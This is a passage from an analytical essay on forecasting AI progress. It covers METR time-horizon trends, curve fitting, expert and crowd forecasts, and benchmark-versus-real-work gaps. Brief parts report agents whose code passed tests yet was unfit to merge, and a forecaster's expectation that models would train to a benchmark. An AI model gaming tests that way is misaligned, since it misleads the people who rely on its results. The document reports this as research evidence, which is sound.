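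Requiring a higher success rate also delays the date. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours. Malo and colleagues project that the 80% horizon will reach a working month between September 2028 and August 2030, depending on which models they include.

### Choosing the window

The date when the time horizon reaches a working month shifts by a year depending on whether the trend is fitted to models since 2019, 2023 or 2024. The most recent models show the current pace of progress, but there are few of them. TH1.1 had only 11 record-setting models in total when METR released it. For the trend since 2023, METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, which alone puts the date anywhere from April to October 2027. METR gives no interval for the trend since 2024.

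A longer window has more data, but may mix periods in which models improved for different reasons. Malo and colleagues also fitted a line to models since 2019, which reaches a horizon of one working month in November 2028. That date is late partly because the line grows more slowly, and partly because it is already below the best models. Their dates imply that the line stood at about four hours in April 2026, when the best model's horizon was at least 16 hours. A forecast from this line therefore assumes that models will fall back to the old trend, as well as improve more slowly from now on. A forecast in which growth slows but does not reverse would apply the slower doubling time to the current horizon.

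The best way to choose a window is by what seems to have caused the growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the release of TH1.1, estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year afterwards. It attributes the change mainly to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model on problems and reward successful attempts. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power. The post therefore expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 and eventually return to doubling every seven months.

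There was little sign of this slowdown by autumn 2026. If the seven-month rate had returned straight after Claude Opus 4.5, the record would have been about 14 hours in September. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, could do tasks that take about a working week, according to Faisal. The two figures come from different task suites, but that alone is unlikely to explain a nearly threefold gap. The slowdown may still come in 2027, so a forecaster who finds the argument for it convincing could use the fast rate for another year and the slow one after that.

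### The case for a plateau

Exponential growth can't go on forever, and the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like it. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which the horizon grows by fewer hours each month, was 6 June 2025. The mean squared error was 27 for this curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

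Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair. It favours the S-curve because they measured errors in minutes, while METR fits its line to the logarithm of the time horizon. An error of 10 minutes is small for GPT-5, which had a horizon of over two hours, but it is hundreds of times GPT-2's horizon. When errors are measured in minutes, the curve's shape therefore depends almost entirely on the most recent half-dozen models.

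The curve has also since proved wrong. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3 (April 2025) and 109 minutes for Grok 4 (July 2025), so the ceiling must be about three and a half hours. METR had already estimated nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks. That estimate was very uncertain, but the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, which is above the ceiling.

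Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which treats a system's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base language model and reasoning, each following its own S-curve. Their fit put the base model's inflection point in November 2024 and predicted one for reasoning in June 2026. Multiplying the curves can produce a long stretch of apparently exponential growth, because one technology starts improving quickly as the other slows down. Their projection stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. It was probably too low well before then, because the original exponential was already far below the record horizon by April.

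Their general argument doesn't depend on those dates. If growth comes from a series of breakthroughs, it continues only as long as new ones arrive, and a curve fitted to past horizons can't show whether they will. Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were. But the version for the machine-learning conference ICML is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

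METR replies that the trend has shown no sign of slowing, and that until it does, the data can't show where it would plateau. Small changes in the horizons would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. In an invented example, three curves start with a doubling time of 131 days and pass through 16 hours in April 2026. One is exponential, and the other two are logistic, with ceilings of 2,000 and 200 hours.

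| Ceiling | Doubling time at 16 hours | Wait for a working month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 days | 15 months |
| 2,000 hours | 132 days | 15 months |
| 200 hours | 142 days | 25 months |

All three doubling times fall well within METR's interval of 107 to 161 days, yet a model on the lowest curve could never do a 200-hour task. METR's point that the data can't locate a plateau also means that the data can't rule one out.

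### The case for faster growth

Growth could also be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. METR's January 2026 list of limitations gives an argument for expecting this eventually. An AI that could do anything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, since no task would be too long for it. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point.

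AI's own contribution to research is a possible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) supposes that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic compounds, and gets superintelligence within a year from a naive extrapolation.

Small changes in the doubling time compound, so they affect the forecast much more after many doublings than after a few. If the next doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take T(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months. The table again starts from 16 hours, with T at 4.3 months.

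| Each doubling takes | Wait for a working month | Wait for a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 16 months | 41 months |
| The same time | 15 months | 30 months |
| 10% less than the last | 13 months | 22 months |

In the last row, the doublings get short enough that infinitely many fit into 43 months, so the horizon would become infinite in late 2029. However, it reaches a working month only two months earlier than in the exponential case. METR notes that the same kind of assumption can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050 in a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and that there is little data to base the assumption on.

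METR's original study tested one curve of this kind, a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. The exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than the hyperbola, and also better than a straight line in hours. Moss's later reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated task difficulty and model ability together, using TH1.1 results up to GPT-5.2, and tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. The four shapes fitted about equally well but led to different dates for a one-month horizon.

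| Growth in the horizon | Average date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Power law, which can bend either way | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Quadratic, which keeps speeding up | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | |

The exponential date is a year later than the one Malo and colleagues got from a similar doubling time. Moss appears to have counted every hour in a calendar month, about 730, and the two extra doublings this requires would explain most of the difference. Comparing forecasts of a "one-month horizon" therefore requires checking how many hours each forecaster means.

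Thomas Kwa replied to Moss that the alternatives would probably fit data going back to 2019 less well, and guessed that an exponential and a power law that bends slightly upwards would fit that data best. Moss then added the older models, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, but the data did not constrain that date.

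The forecast date for a horizon of one working month therefore depends more on the choice of window than on whether growth is exponential or faster. In these examples, the same is true for a working year. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the date moves eight months earlier, while the choice of window moves it by up to 25 months. A plateau would change both forecasts, and the main arguments for expecting one come from outside the horizon data.

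### Testing a trend on models it hasn't seen

A curve with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any set of past horizons, so a good fit is weak evidence that the curve will predict future ones. A better test is to fit the trend using only models released before a cut-off date, then predict the horizon of each later model. If the trend predicts well, the ratios of measured to predicted horizons should scatter around 1.

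Malo and colleagues did this with a cut-off in February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. All eight leading models released afterwards had longer horizons than the trend predicted, and the median ratio of actual to predicted horizon was 3.6. That is nearly two doublings, so if horizons doubled every seven months under the old trend, the typical model arrived about 13 months early.

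The eight misses are not independent, which makes it less surprising that they are all in the same direction. The models attempted the same tasks, and once growth sped up, every later model was bound to be above the old line. The misses are therefore better counted as one finding, that the old trend was too slow. The test doesn't show what should replace it, because a steeper straight line would have passed and a curve that keeps speeding up might have too. Malo and colleagues add that the selection of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have contributed.

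To choose between curve shapes, a forecaster has to fit each one to the same early data and see which best predicts the later results, as Epoch AI did with its eight curves. Ge and colleagues had too few models to hold any back for testing, and said that the choice between their curves and METR's should be based on later data.

Malo and colleagues' own projections, which use horizons only up to April 2026, have had one partial test. Their line through models since 2023 reaches a time horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, around December 2026, and their line through models since 2019 reaches it in November 2027. GPT-6 Astra seems to have reached it in September 2026, about three months before the first date and more than a year before the second, although most of TH2's human times are estimates.

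Malo and colleagues' interval for when the time horizon reaches a working month, April 2027 to February 2028, is too narrow to be a full forecast. They drew 10,000 random samples of the models, fitted a line to each, and reported the middle 90% of the dates. This shows how much the date depends on which models are in the data. But each model keeps the same horizon in every sample, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. Including it would mean resampling the tasks as well and recalculating every model's horizon before fitting the line.

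The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the choice of window and about whether the trend is a straight line. The longer window gives November 2028, which is nine months outside the interval. Malo and colleagues followed METR's rule of leaving out models with horizons over 16 hours. This avoids using unreliable estimates, but leaving out only models with very long horizons pulls the line down. Including those models as lower bounds would avoid this.

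### Whether hours are an even scale

Some critics object that the trend looks exponential only because horizons are measured in hours. Suppose a suite's tasks range from one second to 18 hours, a span of 16 doublings, with equally many tasks in each doubling. When a model's horizon doubles, its success curve shifts by one doubling, and it succeeds on about one sixteenth more of the suite, which adds six percentage points to its score. Steady gains in the score therefore appear as exponential growth in hours. The real data behave similarly. *How to game the METR plot* shows that plain accuracy on the HCAST tasks, which make up most of METR's suite, is enough to predict the trend in horizons.

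Taking hours literally as a measure of ability leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of just over five hours and Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours, so the step between them would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Human times have the same problem, since the contractors who took up to 18 times as long as METR's own maintainers were not 18 times worse at programming.

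Logarithms give more sensible steps, but they aren't perfectly even either. Fithian's flat stretch between two and 30 minutes means that some doublings were easier than others. Models crossed this stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so it may have made growth in that period look too fast. It can't explain the growth since then, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it in February 2025, with a horizon of an hour. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours about a year later, a doubling every three months or so. This rate rests on only two models, though, and the 12-hour estimate may be too high.

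The objection rules out some common claims. A tenfold longer horizon doesn't mean a model is 10 times as capable, and "AI is improving exponentially" is true of hours but not of scores on the same tasks. The objection has little effect on the projected dates, because whether a model succeeds on half of the 167-hour tasks doesn't depend on the forecaster's choice of scale. However, the projection depends on each further doubling being about as hard as the recent ones, and almost all the evidence for that comes from tasks shorter than 30 hours.

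It is also unclear what a 167-hour task should be, since most jobs that take people months involve working with others. METR's suite had no tasks involving repeated exchanges with a person, so METR says there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need the feedback a manager normally gives. Doubling the horizon also does not halve the human work that remains. An AI might need help half as often, but its failures would probably be more complicated and each take a person longer to sort out.

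## Asking forecasters and checking past forecasts

A trend line can be used to predict when AI models will reach a time horizon of one working month, but not what would happen to AI research afterwards, because there are no past cases to fit. Forecasters can at least attempt an answer, and they can also consider things the trend line leaves out, such as a company's plans for its next training run or the chance that nobody will publish a score.

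### Conditional questions

In a conditional question, a forecaster estimates how likely an outcome is if something else happens first. For example, how likely is AI progress to triple in speed if models reach a certain score? The forecaster also estimates the probability without the condition, and the difference between the two probabilities shows how much reaching that score would change the forecaster's estimate.

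The answers have to fit together. If A is the speed-up and B is reaching the score, then:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A if B) + P(not B) × P(A if not B)

Suppose a forecaster gives the speed-up an 8% chance and is 90% sure that models will reach the score. Reaching the score could then raise the chance of a speed-up to at most 0.08 / 0.9, or about 9%. This maximum applies if the speed-up is impossible without the score. Reaching a score that everyone expects therefore can't be strong evidence of a speed-up, although failing to reach it could be strong evidence against one.

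The published result also has to match the question people answered. The discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a mismatch. Panel members had predicted what share of people would pick each scenario as the best match for events, but the report presented these shares as the scenarios' probabilities. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The institute changed the wording after readers objected.

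### The 2025 pilot study

In August 2025, METR and the same institute tried asking conditional questions about AI R&D. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports the answers of eight experts and 10 superforecasters. The experts had done technical AI research or had experience forecasting AI progress, and one had a doctorate in computer science. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of forecasting on general questions, such as those who finished in the top 2% of a large forecasting tournament.

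The main question was about effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants gave the probability of a threefold acceleration, in which effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

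The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that progress in methods for improving a model after its initial training was the most likely to speed up sharply, and that growth in physical computing power was unlikely to.

When the participants supposed that AI systems did better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. METR concluded that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. But neither group thought the acceleration likely even then, perhaps partly because of the deadline. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by January 2027, so AI that reached this level around 2027 would have little time to make a difference. If the first year went at the normal pace, the second would need five years' worth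 of progress.

Participants hardly changed their forecasts when asked to suppose that AI would beat people on RE-Bench with a score of 1.4, mainly because many already expected this by 2027. One thought that score very likely because it was only roughly the average of the best human scores. Others also questioned what it would show. One gave it at least a 50% chance but expected some training to the test, and another said that RE-Bench doesn't capture the novelty and open-ended planning that research needs.

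The experts' forecasts changed more when they supposed that an expert panel had agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They then thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The groups disagreed even more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. This gap didn't close when the groups assumed a tenfold acceleration.

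With only 18 participants, these numbers are not very reliable. The median of eight answers is the average of the middle two, so it can stay the same even when other answers change a lot. On several questions, participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude. Their written explanations also suggested to METR that they had understood the concepts differently.

### Milestones named by AI researchers

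Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in the same two months, August and September 2025, about how AI might automate AI research (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

Seventeen of them expected roughly the same order of events, in which models first become very good at programming and then work more and more independently, until they can make scientific discoveries. Field and colleagues divide this path into three stages:

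- **Research speed-up:** AI tools make researchers faster, but people still have to oversee the work.
- **Collaboration:** AI completes parts of a project alone, while people set the direction.
- **Full automation:** AI carries out whole research cycles without people.

We can't tell which stage a company has reached from the size of a speed-up. One participant imagined that coding would be five times as fast in the first stage and three to five times as fast in the second. Which decisions people still make would be better evidence.

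Four of the 25 participants brought up task length as a way to track progress, from software tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more. METR's recent results come close to 40 hours, but mostly on software tasks. The other 21 participants may not have thought of the measure, so their not mentioning it doesn't necessarily mean they rejected it.

Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, a company could pass a milestone months before outsiders see it on a public benchmark. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers were. The sample probably leans towards people who take the subject seriously, because Field and colleagues recruited partly through papers on self-improving AI, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited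 agreed.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasters can't show that a 20% forecast was right or wrong from a single event, but they can give it a score and average the scores over many questions. The most common method is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and being certain and wrong scores 1.

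At one point, traders on Manifold gave about a 60% chance that the best RE-Bench score at the end of 2025 would be at least 1.0. It was, so that forecast earns (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. A forecast of 90% would have earned 0.01, which may seem like a reason to exaggerate. But someone who really believes 60% expects a worse score from saying 90%:

- **Saying 60%:** 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24
- **Saying 90%:** 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33

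Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule because forecasters get their best expected score by answering honestly. Conditional forecasts can be scored the same way, but only if the condition is met. The pilot's forecasts that assume a RE-Bench score of 1.4 can't be scored yet, since the highest published score is 1.27.

A simple way to check forecasts of quantities is to ask for 80% intervals and count how many contain the result, which should be about four in five.

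### The AI 2025 survey

Binksmith and colleagues collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Respondents came mostly through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. This group was unusually confident in rapid progress, so the survey is a better test of that view than of expert opinion in general. The table combines the median forecasts and results that Epoch AI published with the share of 80% intervals that contained each result.

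| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
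| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

The median forecast for RE-Bench was almost exactly right, and would still have been close if measured against Google's own figure of 1.04. But opinion varied widely. Manifold's traders also had a median of about 1.1, but they gave only a 19% chance to a score between 1.0 and 1.2, and about 40% each to scores below and above that range. A group of 16 forecasters on Metaculus estimated 0.93.

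Some people predicted scores above the estimated maximum of 1.82, apparently without considering that there was a limit. Those who forecast less than 0.9 gave little reasoning, and some called their answers naive guesses. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, two of its staff, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, did worse on RE-Bench than on any other question because they expected faster progress. Both still finished in the top 41 of 413 overall.

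Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the intervals contained the result, which is very close to the ideal. This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks, because hundreds of people forecast the same five numbers. The revenue intervals did much worse, partly because the starting value was out of date. But Epoch AI calculates that tripling a corrected starting value of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

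The survey also shows how much forecasters react to the latest news. While it was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will have its effects, because they interpret the scores differently.

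### Two forecasters who changed their minds

Cotra forecast that the longest horizon of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra went higher in case growth had sped up. Seven weeks later, after the results for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours.

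The result will probably fall between the two guesses. GPT-6 Astra's horizon, about a working week according to Faisal, is well above Cotra's first median and about equal to the 80th percentile. If the record doubles every 3.6 months, it would go from 40 hours to 100 around February 2027, slightly too late for the second guess. A year earlier, Cotra had made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in the AI 2025 survey, but still came third.

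Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has changed direction twice in forecasting AI progress. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought very fast progress was plausible, perhaps including an eight-hour time horizon by August. The best model that month, GPT-5, reached only a little over two hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt cut the probability of fully automated AI R&D by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and predicted that horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years.

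This turned out to be too slow. A doubling time of 170 days, starting from GPT-5, gives a horizon of 11 to 18 hours in September 2026, depending on which of METR's estimates for GPT-5 is used. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 was probably the first model to reach the eight-hour horizon, about six months later than in the fast scenario.

By spring 2026, Greenblatt had raised the probability again, to just under 30%. The exact estimates were about 26% for full automation, where removing the humans would slow progress by only about 5%, and 30% for an easier milestone, AI that contributes more to AI R&D than all the human researchers do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives the main reasons. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas to be about four times as long as on METR's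 suite, but they now seemed to be about 20 times as long. On such tasks, an agent can write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes.

Another of Greenblatt's forecasts can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that, by early 2027, AI will perhaps double the speed of research engineering at leading companies and usually succeed at tasks that take a skilled engineer there a full day. It also predicts that Anthropic's much bolder forecast will be clearly false by mid-2027.

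### Whether the errors run in one direction

Forecasts made several years ahead have tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, to the gold-medal performance that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters' answer has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) summarises Cotra's 2020 report as having a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence. By spring 2026, Cotra's median for AI that contributes more to AI research than people do was early 2030. That milestone is easier, but that probably doesn't explain the whole change.

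Forecasts for the following year show no such pattern. Those in the AI 2025 survey were too low for Cybench and too high for SWE-bench Verified. Bold predictions often fail. For example, *2025 in AI predictions*, which checks public claims against events, includes a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2%. In 2026, forecasts of time horizons have mostly been too low. These include the expectation in *METR Time Horizons* that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, which has been too low so far. But Naam argues that forecasts of the length of tasks AI can do in real research have been far too high.

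These examples aren't a random sample, since people are more likely to write about forecasts that went badly wrong. Still, they suggest that forecasters follow recent news too closely, as survey respondents did with o3 and Greenblatt did with GPT-5. Cotra's revision from 24 hours to over 100 is about two doublings, or seven months of progress at the current rate. An interval for when models will reach a given horizon should therefore probably extend at least seven months in each direction.

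## Testing models on messier work that is hard to check

A forecaster could correctly predict when models will reach a one-month time horizon and still be wrong about AI research if models reach that horizon only on tidy tasks. Researchers use "messiness" to mean the features of real work that test tasks lack. The table compares RE-Bench's task of repairing scrambled embeddings with a decision researchers at an AI company might face about whether to use a new training method in their next large model.

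| | Repairing the embeddings | Deciding on the training method |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reduce the prediction error | Someone has to decide what counts as better |
| Context | The instructions and files contain nearly all of it | Past failures, company plans, what colleagues happen to know |
| Score | A program calculates it | Colleagues weigh the evidence and may disagree |
| Other people | None | Other teams control the code and the chips |
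| Feedback | Within minutes or hours | Perhaps not until the large model has finished training |

METR acknowledges most of this. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, and the original time horizon study by Kwa and colleagues lists five systematic differences between the two, including automatic scoring. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* uses that list to argue that readers risk making too much of even the 80% horizons. METR also says that it, like most benchmark developers, mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. Work that looks out of reach for longer is less likely to get into a suite.

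### Messiness ratings in the original study

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure messiness within their own task suite. They listed 16 features that could make real work harder, such as a limited resource, a novel situation or a need to coordinate in real time, and scored each task by how many it had. The tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above eight. Writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15.

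Agents did worse on messy tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. If that relationship continued, going from three points to 12 would lower the success rate by more than 70 percentage points, leaving agents almost no chance of writing the research paper. But this is a guess, because no task in the suite was that messy.

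Kwa and colleagues also found that success rates had risen at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is mildly encouraging for forecasting research from benchmarks. However, even the messier tasks were clean compared with real research, and the newest models in the study are from early 2025.

### The same code, scored by tests and by people

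METR's *Research Update* (2025) isolated one kind of messiness, the lack of an automatic score. METR took 18 requested changes from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had worked on each for between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, attempted the same changes without seeing the maintainers' tests.

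The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time. For an agent with a horizon of about an hour and a typical slope, METR's formula predicts a 44% success rate on a 1.3-hour task, so the programming itself was about as hard as expected. METR staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none could be merged into the project's main code without changes.

| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
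|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other weaknesses in the code | 64% | 50% |

In every row but the first, the passing code was about as flawed as the failing code. METR estimated that the four passing submissions needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time a maintainer takes to make the change from scratch. An agent that does two-thirds of a job can be useful, but a benchmark would have counted these jobs as finished.

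Four submissions is a very small sample. If half of all code that passes its tests were fit to merge, all four would still be rejected about 6% of the time. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

METR (2026) addressed several of these weaknesses in a study published in March. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes by five models, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The changes were much smaller than in the earlier study. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

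Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed its tests. Some of this code was just untidy or didn't follow the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the software or didn't fix the reported problem at all, which the tests should have caught.

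METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models could do. Each agent had a single attempt, while a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style.

Both studies are out of date as measurements of what AI can do, because the newest model tested in either is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and models have improved greatly since. They are still useful as evidence that a test score and a person's judgment of the same work can differ widely.

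### Time horizons in other fields

METR also applied the time horizon method outside software. It reports that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were poor at seeing what was on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes at making coffee in a real kitchen.

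METR reported that horizons in other fields had also grown exponentially, at similar rates. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which would put screen-based work 23 to 29 months behind software at a doubling time of 131 days. These figures are also from 2025, and developers have worked hard on computer use since then, so the factor may well be different now.

A time horizon may not be meaningful for some work. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with real prices, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of success. Price should roughly track the hours a job takes, so METR's formula would predict that models succeed less often on expensive jobs. METR's list of limitations leaves this result unexplained.

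### METR's judgement tasks of 2026

In the studies so far, a person could at least run the code, but METR's 2026 tests included research work where that isn't possible. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before. On a separate, open-ended research task, it misjudged which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most.

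METR's later evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 has a similar limit. METR (2026) considered it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", mainly because of information from Anthropic and a strong result in a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D. (Anthropic was able to edit the summary before publication, though METR approved the final text.)

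In November, Kinniment and colleagues published work that went further, with tasks that depend on judgement and bear directly on AI R&D. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which is part of METR's own job, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The designer has to choose an ability worth measuring and a task that tests it, and no program can tell whether researchers would learn anything from the result.

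METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably METR's bar is somewhat lower than a design its staff would use. The article doesn't give the number of designs or judges, and two verbal ratings don't show how big the improvement was.

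In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. METR probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper and colleagues, 2026). METR had already used LMCA in its September evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which also tests models on LMCA, describes how the scoring works. The dataset has 287 argumentative positions and 763 critiques of them, all by human writers. A human reference rater gave each critique seven scores between 0 and 1. A model reads the position and the critique, gives its own seven scores, and receives a penalty for each difference. If the reference rater found the critique reasonably clear, the penalty is:

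0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

Each Δ is the difference between the model's score and the rater's. For example, a rater might give a critique 0.6 overall, 0.4 for centrality times strength, and 0.7 for correctness. If a model gives it 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and its other scores match the rater's, its penalty is 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.18. For an unclear critique, only the overall and clarity scores count, each with half the weight.

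LMCA has hundreds of critiques, which is enough to compare models fairly precisely. But it scores models against one person's ratings, so a model can lose points for a disagreement that other philosophers would think reasonable. Comparing the models' scores with other people's scores helps, since those people will also sometimes disagree with the rater. LMCA also tests only whether a model can recognise a good objection, while a researcher has to come up with good objections too.

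### A lower level or slower growth

In all of these tests, models did worse once the work was messier or a person judged it. If that gap stays constant, a forecaster can use the benchmark and add a delay, but if it widens, the benchmark becomes a worse guide every year. Suppose models have a horizon of 40 hours on clean tasks, doubling every four months, and only five hours on messy research tasks. If the messy horizon doubles just as fast, it will reach a working month of 167 hours one year after the clean one does. If it doubles every eight months, it will get there 32 months after the clean one.

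There is strong evidence that models perform worse on messier work, but only weak evidence that they improve more slowly on it. Progress was similar on the messier and cleaner tasks in the original study, and across fields in METR's follow-up. The maintainer study suggests slower improvement, since adjusted acceptance rates rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less than benchmark scores (standard error 5.5). However, the difference falls to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) if the analysis includes only models that were the best at their release. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than benchmark scores.

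Some of the difference may also come from using percentages. The oldest of the five models passed the tests on 30 of 95 problems and the newest on 63, a rise from 32% to 66%. Suppose strict maintainers lower every model's log-odds of success by 1.2, which produces an average gap of about 24 points. Acceptance would then rise from 12% to 37%, about eight points a year slower than the test scores, even though the gap in log-odds is constant. At the rate these models were improving, a gap of 1.2 means that acceptance trails the test scores by about 13 months.

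Naam argues that the gap between benchmark forecasts and work inside OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. If this is correct, it is more relevant than the trends above, which cover older models and only moderately messy tasks. METR's judgement tasks can't settle the question yet, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

### Whether training mainly improves what can be checked

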